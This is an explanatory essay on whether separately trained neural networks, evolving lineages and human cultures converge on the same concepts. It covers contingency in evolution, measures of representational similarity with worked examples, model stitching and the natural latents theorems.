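# Do independent learners discover the same concepts? Convergence and path dependence in evolution, neural networks and human traditions

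## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Learners that develop separately sometimes arrive at the same concepts. Two neural networks trained on different photographs may both come to respond to dogs, and two peoples who have never met may both have a word for birds that excludes bats. Machine learning researchers and anthropologists both ask how much of this agreement the world makes inevitable and how much depends on chance and history. Biologists have argued for longer over the same question about the forms of living things, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

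In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould posed the question as a thought experiment. The book is about the Burgess Shale, a quarry in British Columbia with fossils about 530 million years old. Gould interpreted them as showing a far wider range of animal body plans than exists today. Most of those designs died out. He imagined rewinding "life's tape" to that time, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. Suppose that ten designs in a hundred survive. If their anatomy is better, the same ten will survive every replay, but if the cause is luck or odd circumstance, each replay can leave a different ten, out of more than 17 trillion possible sets. Gould suspected luck and circumstance, and concluded that any replay would follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". In his view, each step has a cause and a historian could explain the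 result afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it at the outset.

Gould had drawn on Simon Conway Morris's work on the Burgess fossils, but Conway Morris came to the opposite view. In *Evolution*, Conway Morris (2010) calls evolution "remarkably predictable" and says it has "surprisingly few choices". He bases this on the many cases in which similar forms arose separately. Flight, for instance, evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropods, the dinosaur group from which birds descend.

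A list of convergent cases, however long, cannot settle the question. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that one could as easily list forms that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons and octopuses. Biologists also rarely know how many lineages faced the same conditions and failed to evolve the trait. To measure how often a trait evolves, researchers have to deliberately run the process several times and count the outcomes.

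Asking Gould's question about concepts requires a few definitions. A learner is anything that acquires structure from its surroundings, such as a neural network in training, a person or a culture. An evolving population resembles a learner in some ways but has no concepts, so it is a comparison case. A concept, or abstraction, is a reusable summary that lets a learner group cases and make predictions. For example, someone who classifies an unfamiliar animal as a dog can guess that it barks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the examples. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. A feature is one component of that pattern, such as a single neuron, that responds to some identifiable property.

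Convergence means that separate learners arrive at similar outcomes, but the term is of little use unless one specifies the level at which they are similar. Blount and colleagues note that the woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur, both extract grubs from dead wood, but the woodpecker uses a beak and a long tongue while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long finger. Similarly, two neural networks can match in behaviour, giving the same answers, but differ in their representations, features or algorithms. Whether a trait counts as convergent also depends on how precisely it is described. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, compare "insulation" with the more specific "blubber": a vaguer trait is more likely to recur, but its recurrence is less informative.

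### Chance and path dependence

Gould used "contingency" for whatever makes replays differ, but never formally defined it. Blount and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the word, which correspond to two versions of the thought experiment. In one passage of Gould's book, the tape goes back to exactly the same state and runs again. In another, the replay begins with a tiny alteration. The exact rewind tests for chance, which means that the same starting point and conditions can lead to different outcomes. The altered rewind tests for path dependence, which means that outcomes depend on the starting point or on earlier steps. "Contingency" is best kept as the general name for outcomes that could have been different for either reason.

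Blount and colleagues, following the philosopher Eric Desjardins, treat chance and history as facets of a single property. This view has some merit, because a mutation that arises by chance in one generation is part of the inherited starting point of the next. Whether the mutation counts as chance or history depends on which generation the observer takes as the start.

The same choice of what to count as the start arises with neural networks. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, usually the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with the same seed rewinds the tape exactly and ideally produces the same network, so the repeat adds no information. Powell and Mariscal likewise remark that rewinding the tape of life is a trivial exercise under strict determinism. Researchers therefore change the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and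 colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five sizes of language model, a network that learns to predict text, with different initial weights and data order for each run. Every difference between two runs of the same size is due to chance if the start is the design and the training text, but the differences mix chance with path dependence if the start is the initial weights.

Researchers can separate the effects of a network's initial weights from those of the order in which it sees its training data. The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used one seed for the weights and another for the data order, and varied them together or one at a time. Researchers can also copy a network. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) trained two copies of one network on different data orders, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural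 networks modulo permutation* (2024) copied "child" networks from a parent at successive points in its training. This is a replay in the proper sense, a process run again from the same or an earlier state to see whether the outcome recurs. Microbiologists do the equivalent when they thaw frozen ancestors of a bacterial population and let them evolve again. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) stresses that a training step depends on more than the current weights, for example on running averages of past updates, so a copy of the weights alone leaves out part of the network's history.

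### Many runs from many starts

How much an experiment can reveal about these causes depends on how many starts it has and how many runs from each. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, set out the possibilities. One run from one start shows nothing about either cause. This is the position of anyone who looks at the actual history of life, or at one trained network. Many runs from one start can reveal chance, but they are silent on path dependence, because the start never varies. One run from each of many starts can reveal whether outcomes differ, but if they do, the experimenter cannot tell whether the starts made the difference or whether a second run from the same start would have differed just as much. Only many runs from each of many starts separate chance, path dependence and necessity, by which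 Xie and colleagues mean that the same outcome recurs in every run from every start. (They use "contingency" for path dependence alone.)

Suppose a learner has to sort a box of blocks and settles on sorting by shape (S), colour (C) or weight (W). We run the learner four times from each of three starts, for twelve runs in all. That gives 18 pairs of runs that share a start and 48 that do not. Agreement is the proportion of pairs in which both runs sort the same way.

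| Causes at work | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Agreement within starts | Agreement between starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (necessity) | S S S S | S S S S | S S S S | 18 of 18 (100%) | 48 of 48 (100%) |
| Chance only | S S S S | S S C C | S S S C | 11 of 18 (61%) | 28 of 48 (58%) |
| Path dependence only | S S S S | C C C C | W W W W | 18 of 18 (100%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| Both | S S S C | C C C W | W W W S | 9 of 18 (50%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |

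Disagreement among runs from the same start indicates chance. If runs from different starts agree less than runs from the same start do, that indicates path dependence. Both signs can be missed when there are too few runs. An experimenter who had only start 1 would see four S's under necessity, chance and path dependence, and could not tell them apart. One who had a single run from each start might see S, C, C in the chance row and S, C, W in the path-dependence row, and would know only that the outcomes differ.

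Four runs per start is still not many. If every run has a three-in-four probability of sorting by shape and otherwise sorts by colour, four runs will all agree about one time in three, so the unanimous start 1 in the chance row is not surprising. The gap between 61% and 58% in that row is not meaningful either. Shuffling the twelve outcomes among the starts many times, and recomputing the gap each time, shows how large a gap luck alone produces.

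Xie and colleagues measure path dependence by dividing the variation among runs from different starts by the variation among runs from the same start. A ratio of 1 would mean that the start makes no difference. With simple disagreement as the measure of variation, the ratio is about 1.6 (81% over 50%) for the bottom row of the table and about 1.07 for the chance row. Their own experiment had four runs from each of six proteins. Every run evolved the binding behaviour that the experimenters had selected for, so the outcome was necessary at the level of function. It was far from necessary at the level of sequence, since pairs of runs differed at 78% of the newly acquired amino acids within a start and at 92% between starts.

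### When agreement is not independent

High agreement between starts shows that the outcome did not depend on what the experimenter varied, but it may still depend on something all the runs shared. Powell and Mariscal raise this objection to catalogues of convergence. The *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean evolved similar specialised forms on separate islands, and some biologists count this as a natural replay of evolution and as evidence against Gould. But the lizards began with nearly the same developmental machinery, the genes and growth processes that build a body, and that machinery may have led them to the same forms. On Gould's view, the machinery could easily have been different, and then the forms might have been different too. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetition" and reserve "true convergence" for the rest. A large number of cases does not help much if they all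 share such conditions. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times, but always in insects and spiders, and only in a world that already had ants. Eyes that form an image are better evidence, because they arose in animal groups with very different bodies and the laws of optics hold everywhere.

At least three things other than the world itself can make learners agree. The first is shared ancestry. Two cultures may have the same concept because both inherited it from a parent culture, or because one borrowed it from the other. The second is shared design. Networks with the same architecture have the same built-in biases, and humans all have much the same brain and senses, so even a concept found in every culture might reflect the human nervous system more than the world. The third is shared training data. A program that learns chess from human games will play human openings, which is little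 evidence that those openings are good. The fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues share both design and data, since they all use one family of architectures, one code base and one collection of English text. Where they agree, this shows only that the seed did not matter.

Agreement among runs of the same design on the same data is still a good guide to what the next such run will do, but it becomes less reliable the more a learner differs from those runs, and is poor for a quite different learner.

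Biologists make roughly this contrast with the terms parallel and convergent evolution. Evolution is usually called parallel when lineages that began alike evolve the same trait, and convergent when lineages that had already diverged do so. According to *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, genetic studies of parallel evolution compare several populations to the same ancestor, while studies of convergent evolution compare each population to a different ancestor. Retraining one network with new seeds is like parallel evolution, and comparing networks with different designs is like convergent evolution.

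The distinction between convergence and parallelism is not sharp, though. In *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026) trace more than a century of dispute over whether to base it on relatedness, the trait's ancestral state, or the mechanism that produced the trait. These criteria conflict: the same amino acid change altered pigmentation in beach mice and in mammoths, while populations of a single species sometimes reach the same trait by different genetic routes. Scossa and colleagues conclude that the cases form a spectrum and use "convergence" for all of it, as do Blount and colleagues. That seems sensible for learners too, provided one says how much the learners had in common to begin with.

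The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about the far end of that spectrum. The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a summary much shorter than a full description contains the information that matters at a distance, that such summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use approximately the same ones.

Whether this hypothesis is true matters in practice to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They can inspect or direct a system in human terms only if something inside it corresponds to those terms. If separate learners converge on human concepts, researchers can expect to find a concept such as deception in a network, and have some reason to hope that it covers the same cases as the human one. If a learner's concepts depend on its history instead, a network might predict just as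 well with concepts that match human ones in familiar cases but differ in others. The hypothesis is about a wide variety of learners, so reruns of one design are weak evidence for it. When a network has learned from human writing, its agreement with people may be partly copying.

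## How to tell whether two learners have the same concept

Two learners can give the same answers, treat the same inputs as similar, have the same features, or use the same algorithm, meaning the steps that lead from input to answer.

Suppose four learners watch two lamps and have to report whether both are in the same state. The left lamp's state is a and the right lamp's is b, with +1 for on and −1 for off. Learner A stores a and b, multiplies them, and answers "same" if the product is positive. The other three give the same answers as A for all four possible inputs. The last two columns of the table compare what they store with what A stores, using measures explained below, on which 1 means full agreement.

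| Learner | What it stores | When it answers "same" | Pattern of similarities (CKA with A) | Features (best match with A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | a × b | the number is positive | 0 | 0 |
| C | (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 | the first number is not zero | 1 | 0.71 |
| D | a and b | their sum is not zero | 1 | 1 |

B gives the same answers as A but has nothing else in common with it. B cannot distinguish two lit lamps from two dark ones, although A stores these as far apart as any two inputs. C stores the inputs with the same distances between them as A does, but rotated by 45 degrees, so neither of its numbers corresponds to a single lamp. D has the same features as A but uses a different algorithm, adding where A multiplies.

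Two learners can also have the same internal representations but give different answers. For example, a learner could store exactly what A stores but report only the left lamp. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show mathematically in *Not all solutions are created equal* that simple linear networks can have similar representations without similar function, and vice versa.

A concept is a way of grouping cases, so the most direct evidence about it is which inputs a learner treats as similar. Most standard measures compare these similarities across learners.

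### The measures

Answers are the easiest thing to compare. A network that classifies pictures usually gives a probability to each possible label, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two such lists, p and q, by summing over the labels y:

D(p, q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The result is zero only if the two lists are identical. Researchers average it over many inputs. Suppose one network gives a picture 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf" and 1% for "sofa", while another gives 90%, 1% and 9%. Both networks answer "dog", but the divergence is 0.18 because they give different probabilities to "wolf" and "sofa". KL divergence compares only the networks' outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves, for a broad class of models, that a small divergence does not guarantee similar internal representations.

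To compare features, researchers can record every neuron's response to the same inputs in both networks, correlate each neuron in one network with each in the other, and look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation:

match = highest value, over all pairings, of the average correlation between paired neurons

This ignores each neuron's scale and the order in which the neurons are listed, but rotation still affects it, which is why C scores only 0.71 against A.

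Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the comparison of networks. It avoids matching neurons altogether. Start with a table for each network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's mean. Next, for every pair of inputs i and j, multiply their two rows entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large when the network responds to the two inputs alike. This gives one table of similarities for each network, K and L, and CKA measures how well they line up:

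CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, but it changes if some directions are stretched more than others. This sensitivity is deliberate. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignored every invertible linear change would give the same score to every pair of full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as inputs. But the sensitivity also means that the few directions in which activity varies most dominate the score.

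Mutual nearest neighbours ignores more. For each of n items, list its k nearest neighbours in each representation, count how many appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over the items:

mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σ (neighbours of item i on both lists) / k

Here two learners, X and Y, have each placed six animals on a line, and k is 2.

| Animal | Position in X | Nearest two in X | Position in Y | Nearest two in Y | Shared |
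|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0 | dog, cat | 14 | dog, cat | 2 |
| dog | 2 | cat, wolf | 10 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| cat | 3 | dog, wolf | 9 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| crow | 10 | hen, cat | 0 | hen, cat | 2 |
| hen | 12 | crow, trout | 3 | crow, cat | 1 |
| trout | 20 | hen, crow | 20 | wolf, dog | 0 |

The learners share 9 of 12 neighbours, a score of 0.75. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so it doesn't change if a representation is rotated or rescaled, or if a whole cluster moves further away while the neighbours stay the same. CKA for the same two lines is 0.03, because the birds lie between the mammals and the trout in X but at the opposite end from the trout in Y. Whether X and Y have similar representations therefore depends on the kind of similarity.

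The choice of measure matters just as much with real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt) reports that common measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations. One way to check a measure is to train a network twice from different seeds and see whether the measure matches each layer with its counterpart. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) describes this check on ten copies each of two image classifiers. CKA matched layers correctly 96% of the time for ResNet-18 but only 35% of the time for a small vision transformer. A measure based on canonical correlations, an older technique that discounts more linear differences, was correct 12.5% and 8% of the time, respectively.

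### What unrelated representations would score

A score of 0.75 is hard to interpret without the null baseline, the score that two unrelated representations would get by chance. For mutual nearest neighbours, if the representations are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in X has a k/(n−1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in Y. The average score is therefore k/(n−1), regardless of the number of neurons. This is 2/5, or 0.4, for the six animals, and below 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

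Chance alone can raise CKA substantially. Over a finite set of inputs, any neuron in one network will correlate slightly with any neuron in the other by accident. CKA in effect adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel, and wider networks have more of them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance baseline grows roughly with the ratio of width to number of inputs. For pure Gaussian noise with n inputs and d neurons in each network, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 neurons and 0.5 for 1,000. CKA can therefore be higher for large networks than for small ones on the same inputs, even if the large networks have no more in common.

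Depth adds a further bias because researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond. Many therefore compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 2-layer networks have 4 pairs of layers to compare, and two 128-layer networks have 16,384. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 16,384 would be nearly four above it. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

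Gröger and colleagues correct for both biases by shuffling. The animals can serve as an example:

1. Score the true pairing of the two representations, which gives 0.75.
2. Leave X alone, deal Y's six positions out to the animals at random, and score again. The wolf may now have the trout's position. Each representation keeps its own width and clusters, and only the correspondence between them is lost. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500 shuffles, but six animals allow only 720 arrangements, so here we can score them all.
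3. Sort the scores, including the true one, and take the score 95% of the way up the list as the threshold. Here it is 8 shared neighbours out of 12, or 0.67.
4. Count how many arrangements score at least as high as the true one. There are 24 of 720, so a score this high would turn up by luck 3.3% of the time.
5. Rescale, so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1: corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), with negative results set to 0. This gives (0.75 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.25.

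The correction is large because high scores are more likely to arise by chance with only six items. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, the threshold might be about 0.01, and a raw score of 0.20 would fall only to 0.19. A wide network's CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 would fall to 0.17.

When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the researcher has to repeat the search after each shuffle. Each shuffle reorders the inputs in the same way for every layer of the second network, and the researcher records the highest score across all layer pairs. The researcher then compares the original highest score with those from the shuffles. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair separately and then picking the best still gave an inflated result.

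The test rules out chance as an explanation for a match, but little else. Two networks can pass it because both preserve similarities already present in the raw pictures, which untrained networks can also do. The test also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the collection holds ten photographs of each dog, the shuffling has to preserve those groups.

### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

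In vision and language models, the correction removes much of the apparent rise in CKA with model capability but leaves the rise in mutual nearest neighbours almost intact. Gröger and colleagues take this to mean that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. But the two measures differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of items and compares how similar they are, while mutual nearest neighbours covers only close pairs and compares only which items are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences.

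To do so they needed a measure that covers the whole collection but disregards distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. One can build it by going through the pairs from closest to furthest and linking each pair unless a chain of links already connects it. The tree always has n−1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common:

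tree overlap = (links in both trees) / (n − 1)

For points on a line, the tree joins neighbours along the line. X's tree links wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–crow, crow–hen and hen–trout. Y's links crow–hen, hen–cat, cat–dog, dog–wolf and wolf–trout. The trees share three of their five links, which gives a score of 0.6. The average score by chance is 2/n, or 0.33 for these six animals.

You and colleagues then make the measure sensitive to distance, without changing the links. Each shared link counts fully only if it has the same length in both representations, after rescaling, and otherwise gets the weight

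w = exp( −|log(length in X) − log(length in Y)| / τ )

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The two lines of animals both have a length of 20, so the example can do without rescaling. Dog–cat has length 1 in both and keeps its full weight. Wolf–dog has length 2 in X and 4 in Y, so its weight is 0.5 at τ = 1 and only 0.001 at τ = 0.1. For crow–hen, with lengths 2 and 3, the weights are 0.67 and 0.02. The overlap falls from 0.6 to 0.43 and then to 0.20, although the learners still agree on the same three links.

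You and colleagues can also apply the same weights to nearest neighbours, which lets them vary scale and distance separately. In their vision and language models, local and global agreement fell at nearly the same rate when the comparison required similar distances. This suggests that the distinction between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global agreement.

However, the tree captures mostly local structure. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the tree. It is therefore unsurprising that tree overlap and mutual nearest neighbours rank model pairs almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.968). Only the longer links between clusters add separate information about global structure. For concepts, agreement about which items belong together probably matters most, since two people can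 both consider wolves and dogs close relatives without agreeing on how close.

### Swapping parts between networks

All these measures only observe. They can show that two networks contain a similar pattern, but not that either network uses it. Model stitching tests use directly, by replacing part of one network with part of another. Researchers take the front layers of network f and the back layers of network g, freeze both, and train only a small linear map T (the stitch) between them:

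stitched network(x) = back of g( T( front of f(x) ) )

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) define the stitching penalty as the error of the stitched network minus the error of g. If the penalty is near zero, g's back layers work about as well with f's representation as with g's own. To check that the stitch alone could not produce a low penalty, they also replaced f's front layers with those of an untrained network. The penalty was then high, especially at later layers.

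Stitching has several advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 columns of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch can discard them. The stitching penalty is also easy to interpret, since a penalty of 3% means three points of lost accuracy. It can also differ by direction, because f may be able to replace part of g even if g can't replace part of f. When Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained with labels to one that had learned its representation without them, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the penalty never exceeded 3%. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two methods by showing that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching.

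A failed stitch may only mean that training did not find a good map. A successful one is also weaker evidence than it seems, as the lamps show. Learner B stores only a × b, while A expects two numbers and multiplies them. If the stitch passes on B's number and a constant 1, A answers correctly every time. But A now receives the same numbers for two dark lamps as for two lit ones, so it gets the right answer without its concept of a single lamp.

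Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, produced the same effect in image networks. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network with a stitch trained on colour patches. The combined network classified colour patches with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Even random noise worked, provided it came in ten clusters, one for each class. The stitch only had to send each cluster to a place that the digit network would give the desired label.

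Earlier, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy when they stitched late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another, which should hold different information. Balogh and Jelasity stitched networks to themselves. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other, but stitches trained on the task met this test for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in the vision transformer. Balogh and Jelasity argue that such stitches produce activity unlike what the receiving layers normally get, which happens to give the right answers.

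Their remedy is direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the activity of g's own front layers instead of to get the labels right. They measure accuracy only afterwards. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself. Direct matching also detects that learner B is different, because no linear function of a × b closely approximates a and b separately. It seems the better default for testing whether two networks have the same concept, and not merely whether one network's activity can be made to work in the other.

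*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* traces the failures to something else ordinary stitching overlooks, which is what changes to the input each network ignores. If each digit always has its own colour in the test pictures, a network that recognises colours can look equivalent to one that recognises digits, even though each ignores changes in the feature the other recognises. The test pictures should therefore include the same digit in different colours and different digits in the same colour.

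Stitching compares the outputs of the learners' front layers, but not how the back layers use them. Learners A and D store the same two numbers, so either could use the other's front half without losing accuracy, even though A multiplies the numbers and D adds them. To tell such algorithms apart, researchers have to change a value inside the learner and see what happens to the answer. If they set the stored value of the left lamp to 0.5 while the right lamp is off, A gets a product of −0.5 and answers "different", while D gets a sum of −0.5, which is not zero, and answers "same".

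## When learners with the same predictions must share concepts

The learners in the lamp example only had to report whether the lamps matched, and they could do that with very different internal workings. A learner that has to predict everything it observes has less freedom in how it works. If two such learners make the same predictions, do they also have to share concepts?

Two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internals, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this point and ask which hidden variables the two models must still share. A hidden variable, or latent, is a quantity that a learner never observes but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor explains a fever and a rash by an infection.

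### The two conditions

Two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, which might be two halves of a picture or the weather on two days. Each has a model that gives a probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a hidden variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob give every combination the same probability but allow them to disagree about anything else.

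Each hidden variable must also account for everything that connects the two observations. This condition, called mediation, means that once the variable's value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

Alice's variable must also meet a second condition, redundancy, which means that one can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed motions in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant one.

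The theorem is that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever hidden variable Bob uses. If Bob's is also a natural latent, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the errors are measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. H(Λ | X) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows X, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the number of bits that X₁ still provides about X₂ for someone who knows Λ. The approximate conditions are:

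mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

### Two coins in a bag

A bag holds two coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times (X₁), and then ten more times (X₂). Alice's hidden variable is which coin was drawn, or equivalently its bias. The flips of a given coin are independent, so mediation holds exactly.

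Redundancy holds approximately. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. Six heads and four tails therefore give odds of 16 to 1, while five of each leave them even. On average, ten flips leave 0.065 bits of uncertainty about the coin, and a hundred would leave less than a billionth of a bit.

Bob has no notion of two coins. Bob's hidden variable is simply the list of the first ten flips, and Bob predicts later flips from it with a formula. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

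(0.8 × 4ᵈ + 0.2) / (4ᵈ + 1)

After six heads and four tails this is 13/17, or 76%, exactly what Alice would predict. Bob's list satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who knows X₁ cannot learn anything more from X₁. Anyone can recover Alice's variable from Bob's list by counting the heads, with 0.065 bits left uncertain, even though Bob never thinks about coins.

The translation works in only one direction, because knowing the coin still leaves 7.2 bits of Bob's list unknown. Bob's list fails the redundancy condition, since the second ten flips do not reveal the order of the first ten. The table compares it with three other hidden variables.

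| Hidden variable | Shared information it misses (bits) | Uncertainty about it given one batch, at worst (bits) | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which coin | 0 | 0.065 | Neither, approximately |
| The first ten flips in order | 0 | 7.3 | Redundancy |
| Which coin, plus a private random bit | 0 | 1.065 | Redundancy |
| A constant | 0.88 | 0 | Mediation |

### Why the theorem holds

Bob's variable accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable can be read from either, so it is part of what connects them, and Bob's variable must contain it. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof of this and shows how the errors add up.

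1. The uncertainty about Alice's variable for someone who knows Bob's has two parts: what X₁ would clear up and what it would not.

 H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁, Λ_B)

2. The second part is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ_A.

3. To bound the first part, suppose X₂ were known as well. X₁ can provide information about Λ_A only through its connection with X₂, which is at most ε_med given Bob's variable, or by settling what X₂ leaves open about Λ_A, which is at most ε_red.

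4. Together these give

 H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

For the two coins, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits, twice the actual uncertainty.

The proof puts Alice's and Bob's variables in one joint probability distribution, although they belong to different models. For readers who doubt this step, the post gives a version about particular values instead of probabilities. This version replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and its steps are almost the same.

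Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker conditions would give Alice the same guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his hidden variable, as with the list of flips, or he could use X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Mediation has to be assumed separately, because a constant is a function of anything and would otherwise qualify.

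This converse covers every conceivable Bob, including one that memorises half the data, but actual learners are a much narrower group. Two people might both remember the first ten flips, or two networks of the same design might store the same arbitrary detail, even though that detail is not a natural latent. Separate learners may therefore share a concept that fails the conditions, but the cause must be something other than their agreement in predictions, such as shared design or ancestry.

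### When the hidden variable is continuous

The bag of coins is an unusually simple case because the coins have only two possible biases, which are far apart. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* makes the same claim for a die of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 rolls, but adds that each batch determines the bias only "to reasonable precision".

Wentworth and Lorell work through a coin for which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails were in the majority, and does the same with a second 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the exact bias determines Carol's majority to within 0.12 bits. (Since the first batch fixes its own majority exactly,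 one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound improves to 0.058.)

Carol's majority is close to redundant but far from a natural latent. It conveys at most one bit, while the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information about the coin, so it leaves nearly 3 bits unaccounted for. The exact bias accounts for all the shared information but is not redundant, because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03 either way.

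Coarse rounding of the bias misses some of the information that the batches share, while fine rounding gives a number that a single batch cannot determine. More flips allow finer rounding but do not remove this trade-off. The errors shrink only relative to the shared information, which keeps growing with more flips. So "the bias is a natural latent" is true in a weaker sense for a continuous quantity than for the two coins.

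A looser definition allows hidden variables that the observations do not determine. It requires only that X₁ add no information about the variable once X₂ is known, and vice versa. The exact bias fails this test by about half a bit, however long the batches are, because doubling the number of flips always narrows the estimate by the same factor. The looser conditions are easier to check in data, but they also allow variables with irrelevant noise attached, such as the coin plus a private random bit, and this noise need not translate.

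It would therefore be useful to know that whenever one variable approximately meets the looser conditions, another approximately meets the strict ones. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of this. One step was invalid and could not be repaired, but a new proof followed a year later.

### What counts as a part, and whether a natural latent exists

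Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Suppose two lamps are wired to the same switch, so that both are on (+1) or both are off (−1). If X₁ is the left lamp and X₂ the right, the position of the switch is a natural latent. The lamps can be described equally well by making X₁ the sum of their values and X₂ the difference. X₁ is then 2 or −2, and X₂ is always 0. These two variables share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant, and the position of the switch no longer qualifies.

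The answer from the natural abstractions programme, the research effort behind these theorems, is that physical influence is local, so the world already comes divided into regions of space and time, and learners receive their observations region by region. Redescribing what happens inside one region is then harmless, and the problem arises only for descriptions that mix distant regions. Ruling out such descriptions is plausible for lamps and trees. It's less convincing as a general rule, because physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and the distances from it, which mixes regions in this way. It would be hard to call a learner unreasonable for finding such a description useful.

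Even once the parts are fixed, there may be no natural latent for learners to share. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some feature computed from X₁ always equals some feature computed from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that feature. They acknowledge that many distributions have no natural latent, exact or approximate. The theorem does not establish whether trees and windows correspond to natural latents, which depends on facts about the world.

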